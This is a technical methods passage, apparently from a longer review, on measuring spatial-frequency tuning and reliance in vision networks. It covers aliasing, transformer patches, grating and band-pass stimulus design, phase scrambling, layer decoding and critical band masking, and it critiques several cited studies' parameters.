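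*Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) identifies subsampling, max-pooling and ReLU as the operations in convolutional networks that can cause aliasing. Convolution without a stride does not cause it. *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2021) explains that when a layer subsamples too coarsely, the high frequencies add to the low ones already there. *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (2021) found that an image classifier did not prevent aliasing in its intermediate layers, although training could in principle produce filters that remove the high frequencies before subsampling. It also found that redundant channels help a network distinguish oscillations in the input. A layer may therefore separate 12 from 100 cpi even if one of its units cannot.

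### Patches in vision transformers

A standard vision transformer divides a 224-pixel image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, each 16 pixels wide. A vertical grating at 14 cpi completes exactly one cycle per patch, so every patch contains identical pixels, and an attention head can distinguish the patches only by their position labels. The same happens at every multiple of 14 cpi, including 28, 56 and 112, so a sweep in octaves from 14 cpi would produce identical patches at every step. A 15 cpi grating shifts by one-fourteenth of a cycle from each patch to the next, just as a 1 cpi grating does, although the two gratings look quite different within a patch.

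Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, developed a set of tests for orientation tuning in vision transformers. They used Gabor patches at 36 orientations, four phases and five frequencies, all at full contrast. The units they tested were residual stream coordinates, MLP neurons, and the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on natural images. In most of the models, orientation influenced activations most strongly in the early or middle layers. A linear decoder recovered orientation with a score above 95% in every layer tested, including those where orientation's influence on activations had declined.

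The method extends only partly to frequency, and Mohan and colleagues leave that extension to future work. To avoid aliasing between patches, they kept their frequencies below $0.75P/2$ cpi, where they define $P$ as the patch size. With 16-pixel patches this gives 6 cpi, just under the grid's limit of 7. With the 32-pixel patches of one model they tested, it gives 12 cpi, well above that model's limit of 3.5, so they may have meant $P$ to be the number of patches per side. In either case, the sweep stops more than two octaves below 56 cpi. Testing a high-frequency pathway requires going past the limit. This is possible because each patch's vector can still encode detail within the patch. The experimenter should avoid multiples of 14 cpi or average over several nearby frequencies.

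Their order of averaging would also have to change. Mohan and colleagues average each unit's response over patches before combining phases. Suppose a unit responds linearly to each patch's content. For a full-field vertical grating with a whole number of cycles, its positive and negative responses cancel across the 14 columns, except at multiples of 14 cpi, where all the patches have the same phase. An extended sweep would therefore show sharp peaks at 14, 28, 42 and 56 cpi for almost any such unit. Squaring the responses before averaging over patches removes this artefact.

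Their statistics also need replacing. For each unit, they select the frequency at which it is most selective for orientation, which may not be the one that excites it most. Their selectivity index and fitted curve assume a circular scale, on which 180 degrees is the same as 0, but frequency doesn't wrap around. To test whether a unit's selectivity could be due to chance, they shuffle the orientation labels and recompute the index. A similar shuffle would work for frequency only with a measure that depends on the order of the frequencies, such as the quality of a smooth fit. The ratio of the largest response to the average wouldn't work, because it would be the same after every shuffle. Five frequencies are also too few for this test, since they have only 120 possible orderings.

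### Phase, contrast and edges

The response of a linear filter to a grating rises and falls with phase, and its average over evenly spaced phases is exactly zero. Averaging therefore works only after a ReLU or similar step has removed the negative values. With four phases, the average after a ReLU still varies by up to 41%, depending on where the unit's best phase falls between the samples. Since the best phase can change with frequency, this may create bumps in the tuning curve. With ten phases, the variation is about 5%. Mohan and colleagues avoid the problem by squaring the responses, averaging over phase and taking the square root:

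$$\bar r(\theta, f) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\phi} r(\theta,\phi,f)^2}.$$

For a linear filter, with or without a ReLU, four evenly spaced phases then give the same result wherever the best phase lies.

Averaging over phase also removes information about whether a unit's response depends on phase. Lima and colleagues report this separately as F1/F0, the amplitude of the response's variation with phase divided by the mean response. The ratio is 0 for a unit whose response doesn't change with phase and about 1.57 for a linear filter followed by a ReLU with no threshold.

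High contrast can flatten a tuning curve. Suppose a unit's response is

$$R = \frac{(c\,g)^2}{(c\,g)^2 + 0.1^2},$$

where $c$ is the contrast and $g$ the unit's sensitivity to the frequency, equal to 1 at 28 cpi and 0.5 at 56 cpi. At full contrast, the response at 56 cpi is 97% of the response at 28 cpi, and the unit seems to have no preference. At a contrast of 0.05, it is only 29%. Transformers are likely to show some of this flattening because they rescale each patch's vector to a standard size before most operations. Lima and colleagues varied contrast and reported the level at which each unit reached half its maximum response. A sweep below that level gives the clearest measure of frequency preference, and repeating it at higher contrasts shows whether the peak stays in place.

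A grating with a hard edge contains unintended frequencies. If a 7 cpi grating fills a square window 64 pixels wide, the cut-off adds components around 56 cpi with about 2% of the main peak's amplitude. These components come from the window's border, so a unit there may respond to the edge as strongly as to any real contour. Fading the grating out with a Gaussian removes them. Full-field gratings have a similar edge where the image meets the padding that convolutional networks add around it. Kong and colleagues reduce this problem by using the central unit, whereas Jang and Tong average over positions, including units at the border.

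### Units that synthetic patterns barely drive

Deep units often respond only to combinations of features that no grating contains. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, measured the responses of AlexNet, an early image classifier, to 362 simple white shapes. Of its units, 13% did not respond to any shape and another 7% responded to only one. In the convolutional layers, the range of responses to the shapes was about as wide as the range to 362 photographs, or wider. From the sixth layer onward, it was only a third to a half as wide.

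They also compared the best shape with the best photograph for the ten units in each layer whose responses most resembled those of curve-selective neurons. The best photograph produced about twice the response of the best shape in layers two to four, four to five times the response in layers six and seven, and more than eight times in the output layer. Part of this gap exists because they chose the best photograph from 50,000 and the best shape from 362. The comparison of ranges used equal numbers of photographs and shapes, so it is better evidence that simple patterns drive deep units poorly.

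Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for gratings, which are simpler still. An experimenter can make it by dividing each unit's peak response to gratings by a high percentile of its responses to photographs, such as the 99th percentile over a few thousand. If a unit has a smooth tuning curve but reaches only 5% of that level, the curve describes a minor part of its behaviour. Kong and colleagues' rule would still include this unit, because it keeps any unit whose curve is not flat.

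Pospisil and colleagues used two controls that would also suit a frequency sweep. They refitted their model of curve selectivity after shuffling each unit's responses, and the correlation fell below 0.07 for 99% of units. They also tested an untrained network, in which only about 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5. Measuring frequency tuning in an untrained network would show how much of it comes from filter sizes and strides alone.

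### Tuning can change with the stimuli

A tuning curve measured with one set of images may not hold for another. Sharpee, Sugihara and colleagues (2006), in *Adaptive Filtering Enhances Information Transmission in Visual Cortex*, recorded from 40 neurons in the primary visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. They alternated woodland videos with random noise of the same average brightness and contrast, and estimated the filter that best explained each neuron's responses to each type of stimulus. The preferred frequency barely changed, but for the unchanging part of the signal, the neurons were less sensitive to low frequencies during the woodland videos, which are rich in low frequencies, than during the noise. Sensitivity to middle and high frequencies stayed the same.

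The neurons were adapting. After a switch to natural videos, the filter estimated from those videos explained the responses increasingly well, with a time constant of about 42 seconds. After a switch to noise, the same filter explained them less and less well, over about 22 minutes. Sharpee and colleagues needed this evidence because a neuron with a fixed but nonlinear response can also produce different filter estimates for different stimuli, just as a straight line fitted to part of a curve has a slope that depends on the part chosen.

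A frozen image classifier does not adapt. Its weights are fixed and one image has no effect on the response to the next, so the order of the gratings does not matter. One exception occurs when the experimenter accidentally leaves a network with batch normalisation in training mode. The network then rescales its activations using the average and spread of the current batch, so its response to a grating depends on the other images in the batch.

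Nonlinearity can still make a frozen network's tuning differ between gratings and photographs. *JLD* (2026) gives an example using a measure of perceptual distance built from a network's features. When the researchers added a grating of one cycle per 8 pixels to 16 photographs, the measure became less sensitive to the grating as the contrast of the surrounding area increased (median rank correlation −0.89). An experimenter can check a candidate pathway the same way, by adding faint gratings to photographs and recording how much each one changes the pathway's activation. If the preferred frequency matches the one measured on a plain grey background, the grating result is more likely to apply to natural images. If only the low-frequency side of the tuning curve changes, as in the cats, the peak is still informative, but the bandwidth applies only to the background used to measure it.

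## Building band-pass natural images and reading the model's internal responses

A tuning curve measured with gratings predicts how a unit should respond to the same frequencies in a photograph. To test this, an experimenter records the unit's activation on photographs filtered to keep only one frequency band (band-pass images) or remove only one (band-stop images). Filtered photographs contain the edges and textures that gratings lack, but they are harder to make correctly because nearly every filtering step can change something besides frequency.

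### From photograph to band-pass image

The experimenter first resizes and crops the photograph $I$ to the model's input size, subtracts its mean brightness $\mu$ and takes the Fourier transform. The next step multiplies the amplitude of every wave by a gain $M(f)$, called the mask, which depends only on the wave's frequency. Inverting the transform gives the filtered pattern $J$, which still needs a mean and a contrast:

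$$J = \mathcal F^{-1}\big[M(f)\,\mathcal F(I-\mu)\big], \qquad I_{\text{band}} = \mu + c\,\frac{J}{\mathrm{sd}(J)}.$$

Here $c$ is the desired standard deviation of the pixels. Using $\mu + J$ instead leaves the band at its natural contrast. The mask is a ring in the $(f_x, f_y)$ plane, so it passes all orientations equally. A band-stop image uses $1-M$ in place of $M$. The model's colour normalisation comes last, as it does in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026).

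### Choosing a mask

A log-Gaussian mask has the same shape as the tuning curve fitted to gratings:

$$M(f) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\log_2 f - \log_2 f_0)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The gain falls to one half where $\log_2 f$ differs from $\log_2 f_0$ by $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln 2}$. The full width at half maximum is therefore $2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln 2} = 2.355\sigma$ octaves. A width of one octave requires $\sigma = 1/2.355 \approx 0.42$. For the band from 28 to 56 cpi, $f_0$ is the geometric mean of the two edges, 39.6 cpi.

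*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used this mask for that band, with $\sigma = 0.4246$ and a centre given as 4.5 octaves. If 4.5 were $\log_2$ of the frequency in cpi, the centre would be 22.6 cpi, which is outside the band. Counting 4.5 octaves up from 1.75 cpi gives 39.6 cpi, so the octaves were probably measured from there. Before copying the number into new code, it helps to check which frequency that code measures octaves from.

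The table compares this mask with the common alternatives, each built for 28 to 56 cpi. The values in the last column are for a photograph with equal energy in every octave.

| Mask | Gain | Width at half height (octaves) | Energy from outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-edged | 1 inside the band, 0 outside | 1.0 | 0% |
| Difference of two Gaussians, one twice as wide as the other | $e^{-f^2/2s_2^2} - e^{-f^2/2s_1^2}$ | 1.9 | 39% |
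| Butterworth, order $n=2$ | $\dfrac{1}{1+(f/56)^{2n}} \cdot \dfrac{1}{1+(28/f)^{2n}}$ | 1.5 | 28% |
| Butterworth, order $n=6$ | as above | 1.0 | 6% |
| Log-Gaussian, $\sigma = 0.42$ | as above, with $f_0 = 39.6$ | 1.0 | 10% |

The easiest method to program is the difference of Gaussians, which subtracts one blurred copy of a photograph from another. The band it produces is never narrower than about 1.8 octaves, however close the two blurs are. Ashtiani, Kheradpisheh and colleagues (2017) used this method in *Object categorization in finer levels requires higher spatial frequencies* to make an intermediate band that spans two octaves at half height and passes only 57% of the amplitude at its peak. In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) subtracted a blur of 2 pixels from a blur of 1 pixel and called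 the result high-pass, but on their 224-pixel images it passes roughly 16 to 60 cycles per image and almost nothing near 112.

The choice of mask can reverse a result. In *Effects of Spatial Frequency Filtering Choices on the Perception of Filtered Images*, Perfetto, Wilder and Walther (2020) asked people to sort briefly flashed scenes into six categories. With hard-edged filters, people did better on the low-pass images. With Gaussian filters, they did better on the high-pass images, presumably because low frequencies had leaked into them. Butterworth filters produced no difference between the two, and Perfetto and colleagues recommend order 2 as a compromise. Order 2 suits their experiment, where more than 2.5 octaves separated the low and high bands, but it leaks too much for neighbouring one-octave bands.

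The meaning of "cut-off" also varies between papers. At the nominal cut-off, a Butterworth filter passes half the amplitude, while the Gaussian in *Fourier ring correlation simplifies image restoration in fluorescence microscopy* passes 61%. Stating the frequency at which the filter passes half the amplitude avoids the ambiguity.

### Ringing, borders, clipping and resizing

A hard-edged frequency mask produces ripples alongside every sharp edge in the photograph, an effect called ringing. After low-pass filtering with such a mask, the brightness next to a straight edge overshoots by about 9% of the jump across the edge and then oscillates. The ripples lie inside the intended band, so the spectrum of the filtered image looks correct. But the image now has faint parallel stripes where the photograph had, say, a smooth wall, and a unit tuned to stripes may respond to them. A mask with gradual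 edges makes the ripples die out over a shorter distance.

The Fourier transform treats opposite borders of an image as adjacent, so filtering a photograph with bright sky at the top and dark ground at the bottom produces a false contour along both borders. The usual remedy is to extend the photograph with its mirror image, filter the larger picture and crop it to the original area. A pattern at 28 cpi in the original photograph completes 56 cycles in a picture twice as wide, so the mask's frequencies must double too.

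Filtered photographs, like noise textures, can be distorted by clipping. Perfetto and colleagues deliberately clipped their images at two standard deviations, which affected about 4% of pixels. If the pixel values have a Gaussian distribution, this turns about 1% of the variance into distortion, some of it at frequencies outside the band. That is tolerable in experiments with human viewers, but it is a problem for a claim about how a unit responds to a band that is supposed to be empty. Toosi, Karami and colleagues (2025), in *The spatial frequency representation predicts category coding in the inferior temporal cortex*, set the mean to 128 and the standard deviation to only 8, so only pixels about 16 standard deviations from the mean would be clipped. Images for a network can also be left unclipped, because it accepts values outside the displayable range, though its training images contained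 no such values.

Perfetto and colleagues also recommend taking the absolute value of every pixel in high-pass images, but this step should be used only with human observers. High-pass images look like photographic negatives, with light and dark lines on grey. Taking the absolute value draws both kinds of line as dark, which raised people's accuracy from 49.3% to 57.4%. As Perfetto and colleagues acknowledge, it also creates new low frequencies wherever the density of the lines varies, so a unit tuned to coarse patterns could respond to an image that supposedly has none.

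Resizing or cropping an image after filtering can shift its frequency band. Many models' standard preprocessing scales a photograph to 256 pixels and then crops out the central 224. A pattern of 28 cpi at 256 pixels keeps its period of 9.1 pixels, but only 24.5 cycles fit in the crop. Saving the filtered image as a JPEG can also add unwanted frequencies, because the format compresses each block of 8 × 8 pixels separately. Any visible block edges repeat at 28 cpi on a 224-pixel input.

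Shrinking an image acts as a low-pass filter, and a model may do it without the experimenter noticing. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that Imagen, an image generator that researchers had adapted for classification, shrinks its input to 64 pixels, which cannot carry frequencies above 32 cpi. This may help explain why Imagen's errors are unusually similar to people's, for which its generative training had seemed a likely reason. When Wolff, Klein and colleagues shrank an ordinary classifier's test images to 64 pixels and enlarged them again, its agreement with people's errors rose from 0.28 to 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Imagen scored 0.31. An experimenter should therefore check what size the image is when it reaches the first layer before designing any bands.

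### Whether to equalise contrast

If amplitude falls as $1/f$ and the spectrum covers seven octaves, from 0.875 to 112 cpi, each octave holds about a seventh of the photograph's variance. Contrast is the square root of variance, so a one-octave image has $\sqrt{1/7}$, or 38%, of the original contrast. A log-Gaussian mask, which attenuates most of the band slightly, leaves about 33%. A band-stop image has $\sqrt{6/7}$, or 93%.

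With this spectrum, all the bands have equally low contrast. With the steeper $1/f^{1.5}$ spectrum that Randono found in one collection, the lowest octave keeps 71% of the original contrast and the highest only 9%.

Such differences in contrast can be mistaken for frequency tuning, which is the main reason to equalise contrast. In another experiment by Perfetto and colleagues, 21 people sorted scenes at natural contrast. Their accuracy was 48.6% for low frequencies and 17.3%, close to chance, for high frequencies. When the images had equal contrast, the accuracies were 52.3% and 53.9%. Perfetto and colleagues also describe a brain-imaging study by Kauffmann and colleagues in which a scene-selective region responded more to low frequencies at natural contrast and more to high frequencies at equal contrast. Contrast is a strong alternative explanation in early vision generally. When Leutenegger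 used networks to predict activity in the human primary visual cortex, a baseline containing only local brightness and contrast predicted it better than every network.

There are also reasons not to equalise contrast across bands. The network learned from photographs in which fine detail is faint, and its weights may compensate for that. Under the steeper spectrum, restoring the top octave to the photograph's original contrast multiplies it by 11, including any camera noise and compression artefacts. A strong response to such an image shows that the unit is sensitive to high frequencies, but they may still contribute little to its activation on ordinary photographs. Equalising each image separately also amplifies a foggy landscape more than a brick wall, which erases real differences between them. Applying one gain per band to the whole collection preserves these differences.

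The experimenter should report both versions, because the equal-contrast version measures what the unit is tuned to, while the natural-contrast version measures how much each band drives it in practice. A unit that prefers high frequencies only at equal contrast is selective for them, but that band contributes little to its usual activity. If a unit prefers low frequencies only at natural contrast, it may just be responding to contrast.

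### Scrambling the phase within a band

Instead of removing a band, the experimenter can keep its energy and destroy its structure. Phase determines where the waves line up to form edges, so randomising the phases turns the band into a texture with the same amplitude spectrum. Shao and colleagues blend the original phase $\phi$ with a random phase $\phi_r$ according to the mask:

$$\phi' = \arg\!\big(M e^{i\phi} + (1-M)e^{i\phi_r}\big).$$

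This preserves the structure inside the band and scrambles it elsewhere. Replacing $M$ with $1-M$ does the opposite. The amplitudes don't change, so the contrast problem largely disappears. Where $M = 0.5$, the new phase is midway between the original and the random one, so some structure survives at the edges of the band.

Scrambling appears to target a band more precisely than filtering does. Shao and colleagues added scrambled or filtered images to the training of ResNet-18 networks, and the scrambled ones shifted the networks' frequency reliance into the intended band more exactly. Classifiers also use phase. Garity, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models*, combined the phases of one photograph with the amplitudes of another and tested more than 150 models on 5,000 of these hybrids. Models that were more accurate on ordinary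 photographs more often recognised the object in the photograph that supplied the phases, though even the best reached only about half of human performance.

The inverse transform gives real pixel values only if the random phase at $(-f_x, -f_y)$ is the negative of the phase at $(f_x, f_y)$. Toosi and colleagues did not impose this condition and kept only the real part of the result. This removes half the energy on average and multiplies each amplitude by a different random factor. Adjusting the contrast afterwards corrects only the average energy loss. Taking the phases from the Fourier transform of a noise image satisfies the condition automatically. In colour photographs, adding the same random phase to all three channels preserves the relations between them.

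Scrambling also spreads a band's energy evenly over the picture. Detail that was confined to a bird's feathers now covers the sky as well, which changes the local contrast in the small region that a unit responds to. The experimenter should therefore average over positions and many photographs. Even then, a simple edge filter's average response may differ slightly before and after scrambling. Most values in a filtered photograph tend to be near zero, with a few large ones. If they follow a Laplace distribution, their mean absolute value is 0.71 standard deviations, compared with 0.80 for the Gaussian values that scrambling produces, so an increase of about 13% after scrambling may reflect the statistics of the image. A large drop suggests that the unit responds to aligned edges rather than to the band's energy.

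### Images unlike any in the training set

A photograph without its low frequencies is unlike anything in a normal training set, and a network may respond oddly to it for that reason alone. Yedla and Dubey (2020), in *On the Performance of Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed this with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network classified 95% of the normal test images correctly but only 14% of one high-pass version. After they added randomly filtered images to the training set, accuracy on that version rose to 85%, while accuracy on normal images fell by one percentage point. The high-pass images therefore contained enough information for the network to classify most of them.

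A network's familiarity with blurred images has to come from recent training. *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency* compared a network trained on blurred photographs and then sharp ones with a network trained only on sharp ones. On the most blurred test images, the blurred-then-sharp network did no better than the sharp-only network, but a network trained on a mixture of blurred and sharp photographs throughout exceeded human accuracy by about 10%.

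Retraining, however, is a poor control for a claim about a particular circuit. Jang and Tong found that training on blurred images changes which frequencies the units prefer, so the retrained network may no longer contain that circuit. Retraining can show that a band carries usable information, but the original units' responses have to be measured in the original network.

A gentler control is to weaken a band by 10 or 20% instead of removing it. The images remain close to ordinary photographs, and dividing the change in a unit's activation by the amount of contrast removed gives its sensitivity to the band. If the unit responds smoothly to small reductions but changes abruptly when the band is removed, the abrupt change may come from the images being unfamiliar to the model. Removing an equal amount of energy from a different band provides a comparison, as does checking whether the layer's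 activations on filtered images fall within their range on several thousand unfiltered ones.

### Predicting a unit's band responses

Gratings and filtered photographs can be compared quantitatively. Take a unit with a log-Gaussian tuning curve centred on $f_0$, with a standard deviation of $s$ octaves and no baseline activity, and suppose its response is proportional to contrast. The squared response to a band-pass image is the sum, over all frequencies, of the image's energy multiplied by the square of the unit's sensitivity. With equal energy in every octave and images of equal contrast, this is an integral of two Gaussians, and the root-mean-square response to a band centred on $f_b$ is

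$$r(f_b) = r(f_0)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\log_2 f_b - \log_2 f_0)^2}{2(s^2+\sigma^2)}\right).$$

The mask widens the measured tuning curve. For example, a unit with $f_0 = 28$ cpi and $s = 0.5$ has a bandwidth of 1.18 octaves when measured with gratings, but it should be 1.54 octaves when measured with photographs filtered to a one-octave band. The unit's response to bands centred on 14 and 56 cpi should be 31% of its response to the band at 28 cpi, and its response to the band at 7 cpi should be 1% of it.

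The experimenter fixes these predictions before measuring the responses to a few hundred photographs. A flatter curve than predicted suggests saturation, in which case repeating the test at lower contrast should sharpen the curve. If the peak moves, the grating result does not hold for natural images. If the peak stays in place but the responses are several times stronger than predicted, the unit probably depends on structures that gratings lack, and scrambling the phases of the photographs should remove the excess.

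Testing the high-low frequency detectors of InceptionV1 requires an image with two frequency bands side by side. The experimenter can blend two filtered versions of the same photograph, with the high band on the left and the low band on the right, using a gradual transition so that the seam does not form an edge. The tuning of the two texture factors predicts which detectors should respond, and swapping the sides should switch the response to the detectors with the opposite orientation.

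### Comparing whole layers

An experimenter can measure how much filtering changes a layer's activity by correlating its activations for a full photograph with those for the filtered version. Yoshihara and colleagues did this in AlexNet with sharp photographs and copies blurred by 4 pixels, which halves the amplitude at about 10 cpi. In a network trained only on sharp photographs, the average correlation was 0.76 in the first layer and fell through the later convolutional layers. In a network trained on both sharp and blurred photographs, it was 0.84 in the first layer and stayed high.

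As baselines, they correlated the responses to sharp and blurred versions of different photographs, either from the same class or from different classes. Both baselines were close to zero in the convolutional layers, so the correlations of 0.76 and 0.84 reflected what was in each photograph. They also compared the low-pass images with images containing only the band from 16 to 60 cpi. These correlations were low in the convolutional layers even when both versions came from the same photograph, and at the output the average for images of the same class never exceeded 0.3.

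Such baselines matter because some units are more active than others whatever the image, and this shared profile alone can produce a high correlation. In one data set Leutenegger examined, untrained networks had seemed to match human brain activity better than trained ones by a margin of 0.030. Removing the average response profile from the brain recordings reduced the margin to 0.005. The equivalent step in a frequency experiment is to subtract each unit's mean over all the photographs before correlating. Correlation also ignores overall strength, so a layer still scores 1 if every unit's activity halves. Reporting the ratio of the activations' sizes alongside the correlation reveals such a change.

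### Decoding each band layer by layer

Unlike correlation, which gives one number for a whole layer, decoding tests each band separately. In *Beyond Compression*, Kitessa and Zhao (2026) divided the spectra of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 12 bands, each about 0.6 octaves wide on a 224-pixel input. They then used ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large weights, to predict each band's share of a photograph's energy from the activations of a frozen vision transformer. They define a band's spectral accessibility as the correlation between its predicted and true shares on photographs held out from the fit. The table gives the average accessibility over the bands.

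| Model | Patch embedding | Middle layer | Last layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.331 | 0.714 | 0.520 | 0.518 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.260 | 0.761 | 0.568 | 0.562 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 0.375 | 0.754 | 0.595 | 0.508 |

In every model, the frequency bands were easiest to decode in the middle layers. A second set of 10,000 photographs, from the COCO collection, gave the same pattern.

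CLIP's last step compresses its image vector, for example from 1,024 numbers to 768, so that CLIP can compare it with text. Any compression may lose information. To find out whether this one loses particular frequencies, Kitessa and Zhao compared it with 20 random projections to the same size. If $\alpha_k$ is the accessibility of band $k$ before the step and $\alpha_k'$ its accessibility afterwards, their measure is

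$$\mathrm{RSL}_k = \frac{\alpha_k - \alpha_k'}{\alpha_k} - \left\langle\frac{\alpha_k - \alpha_k^{\text{rand}}}{\alpha_k}\right\rangle,$$

where the brackets denote the average over the random projections. For CLIP it stayed within about 0.035 of zero in every band. The learned projection therefore did no more damage to any band than a random one would.

For DINOv2 the measure was between 0.10 and 0.22, with the largest losses at low to middle frequencies. The two vectors compared come from the same layer. One is the average of the patches, and the other is the class token, an extra vector that gathers information from the patches. Both have the same size, so the baseline for dimensionality reduction is a random rotation. Rotating the activations doesn't change the predictions of a ridge regression, so this baseline is always zero and comparing against it adds nothing. The result shows that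 the bands are harder to decode from the class token than from the patch average.

The low scores at the patch embedding probably have a similar explanation. Kitessa and Zhao averaged the embedding over all patches before fitting the regression. Because the embedding is linear, this gives the same result as averaging the patches' pixels first. Most waves cancel in that average, as they do when gratings are averaged across patches. Kitessa and Zhao instead attribute the low scores to patches acting as a low-pass filter. Squaring the embeddings before averaging them would be a fairer test.

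Their energy measure may have a problem too. They multiplied each photograph by a Hann window, which fades it to black at the edges, to avoid the false contours at the borders. They then removed the zero-frequency component, but they do not mention subtracting the mean brightness before applying the window. Without that step, the fading adds a pattern of one cycle per image whose strength depends on the mean. In a photograph whose standard deviation is half its mean, this pattern would make up roughly two-thirds of the measured energy, all of it in the lowest band. Every other band's share would then depend heavily on overall contrast, and a regression could predict the shares from contrast alone. Subtracting the mean first prevents this.

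A decoding test also needs an untrained network for comparison. Toosi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the last four layers of nine convolutional networks to identify which of five bands an image contained, a task with a chance level of 20%. ResNet-18 reached 96% with trained weights and 94% with random weights. VGG-11 reached 94% and 93%, and CORNet-Z did slightly better untrained. Training made a large difference in other networks, such as EfficientNet-B0, which rose from 30% to 94%. So in ResNet-18, decoding a band from a candidate pathway would be weak evidence that the network had learned to process that band, unless accuracy from the same units was much lower with random weights.

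## Measuring which frequency bands the model's decisions depend on

Before attributing a model's use of fine detail to a pathway, an experimenter has to show that the model's decisions depend on fine detail. Decoding can't show this, and neither can ablation alone. If disabling the pathway lowers accuracy by ten points, but removing the high-frequency band from the photographs lowers it by only two, most of the ten-point loss probably comes from something else the pathway does. If removing the band doesn't lower accuracy, then accuracy can't test the claim, because disabling even a pathway that carried the whole band might not change any answers. Measuring reliance on the same images and classes as the later ablation lets the experimenter compare the two losses.

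### Four measures of reliance

| Measure | What a large effect indicates | Main confounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on band-pass images | The band alone supports some decisions | Unfamiliar images; faint contrast |
| Change on band-stop images | Decisions on ordinary images use the band | Other bands can fill in; bands differ in energy |
| Accuracy under noise confined to a band | Activity in the band can disrupt decisions | Noise may excite units that ordinary recognition doesn't need |
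| Spectrum of adversarial perturbations | Tiny changes in the band move decisions most | Sensitivity differs from use; high octaves contain more waves |

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, used a version of the first measure on 48 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet in different ways. They tested each network on low-pass and high-pass photographs at four cut-offs, about 11, 22, 33 and 44 cpi, and divided each accuracy by the network's accuracy on unfiltered photographs. Even the network that did best on high-pass images averaged only 9%. The high-pass images kept their natural contrast, which made them almost invisible to people, so the low scores may partly reflect faintness. The filter was also a hard-edged square in the frequency plane, so the low-pass version with a 33 cpi cut-off let through diagonal patterns up to about 47 cpi.

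Band-stop images stay closer to ordinary photographs, but testing with them can miss bands that the model uses. If a network uses three bands to recognise a dog but needs only one of them, it will still recognise the dog when any single band is removed. A low band-stop score therefore means that the model can do without the band when the others are present.

Adding noise can make a frequency band seem more important than it is. A unit tuned to 56 cpi may contribute little to recognition but still disrupt the decision when strong noise drives it far beyond its usual range. The signal-to-noise ratio also depends on the photographs. Noise of equal strength in every octave is a fair test if each octave of the image holds equal energy. If the images' energy falls more steeply with frequency, the same noise masks the high octaves more than the low ones.

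An adversarial attack searches for the small change $\tau$ to an image $x$ that most increases the model's loss $L$ for the correct label $y$:

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\|\tau\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+\tau),\,y\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ limits the change to any pixel. The experimenter then takes the Fourier transform of $\tau^*$ and records how much of its power falls in each band. A linear classifier shows why this differs from the band's contribution to ordinary decisions. Suppose it gives equal weight to a wave at 7 cpi and one at 56 cpi. An attacker with a fixed total energy will change both equally. In a photograph, however, the 7 cpi wave has about eight times the amplitude and moves the classifier's score eight times as much.

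### Critical band masking

The best-known method for measuring which frequencies a model relies on, critical band masking, uses noise. The physicist Harvey Fletcher devised it to study hearing, and Joshua Solomon and Denis Pelli adapted it in 1994 to find the frequencies people use to read letters. Subramanian and colleagues, including Pelli, extended it to photographs and neural networks.

They drew 1,100 ImageNet photographs from 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven, cropped them to 224 pixels and converted them to greyscale. They also reduced the contrast to 20% so that they could add strong noise without clipping. They then added Gaussian noise to each photograph, filtered to one of the seven octave bands centred from 1.75 to 112 cpi, with a standard deviation of 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16. The seven bands and four nonzero noise levels gave 28 conditions, and the noise-free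 condition brought the total to 29.

Fourteen people viewed the images online with no time limit and clicked one of 16 category buttons for each. Seventy-six pretrained networks classified the same images. The networks output probabilities for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so Subramanian and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the classes within each of the 16 categories and took the category with the highest average as the network's answer.

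For each band, the threshold is the weakest noise that brings accuracy down to 50%. Subramanian and colleagues converted it to a score $t$ from 4, if noise of 0.02 was enough, down to 1 for 0.16, or to 0 if even the strongest noise was not enough. Numbering the bands from $x=0$ at 1.75 cpi to $x=6$ at 112 cpi, they fitted

$$t(x) = A\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

They call this curve the observer's channel. Its centre is $1.75\times 2^{\mu}$ cpi, its width at half height is again $2.355\sigma$ octaves, and its peak sensitivity is $2^{A-4}$.

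The curve for the average person had $A=4$, $\mu=4.5$ and $\sigma=0.42$, which gives a centre of 39.6 cpi and a width of 1.00 octave. Earlier experiments had found similarly narrow channels for letters and gratings. The networks' channels were about two to four times as wide as the human one. ResNet-50's, for example, was centred at almost the same frequency but spanned 4.0 octaves. As a result, noise at low and high frequencies that people could ignore impaired the networks.

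The human width is less certain than the figure of 1.00 octaves suggests. With the published parameters, the curve has a height of 2 at 28 and 56 cpi and almost 0 in the other five bands, so the scores behind it were most likely two 2s and five 0s. Two equal points do not determine the width of a Gaussian. A taller, narrower curve centred between them can also pass through both, and a curve 1.4 octaves wide comes within 0.13 of all seven scores. The fit seems to have given one octave because $A$ was capped at 4, the top of the scale. Fits to individual people averaged 1.43 octaves, with a standard deviation of 0.54. People still differ from the networks whatever the exact width, because noise disrupted people in two neighbouring bands and the networks over a wider range.

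The network widths are approximate too. Because each score can take only five values, different networks often received identical fits, as ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 did. Subramanian and colleagues report widths of 2.30 to 5.98 octaves in their text, but the values of $\sigma$ in their appendix imply a range of 2.3 to 8.9 octaves. The top of that range is wider than the full span of the noise bands, which is about seven octaves.

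### Thirty images per condition

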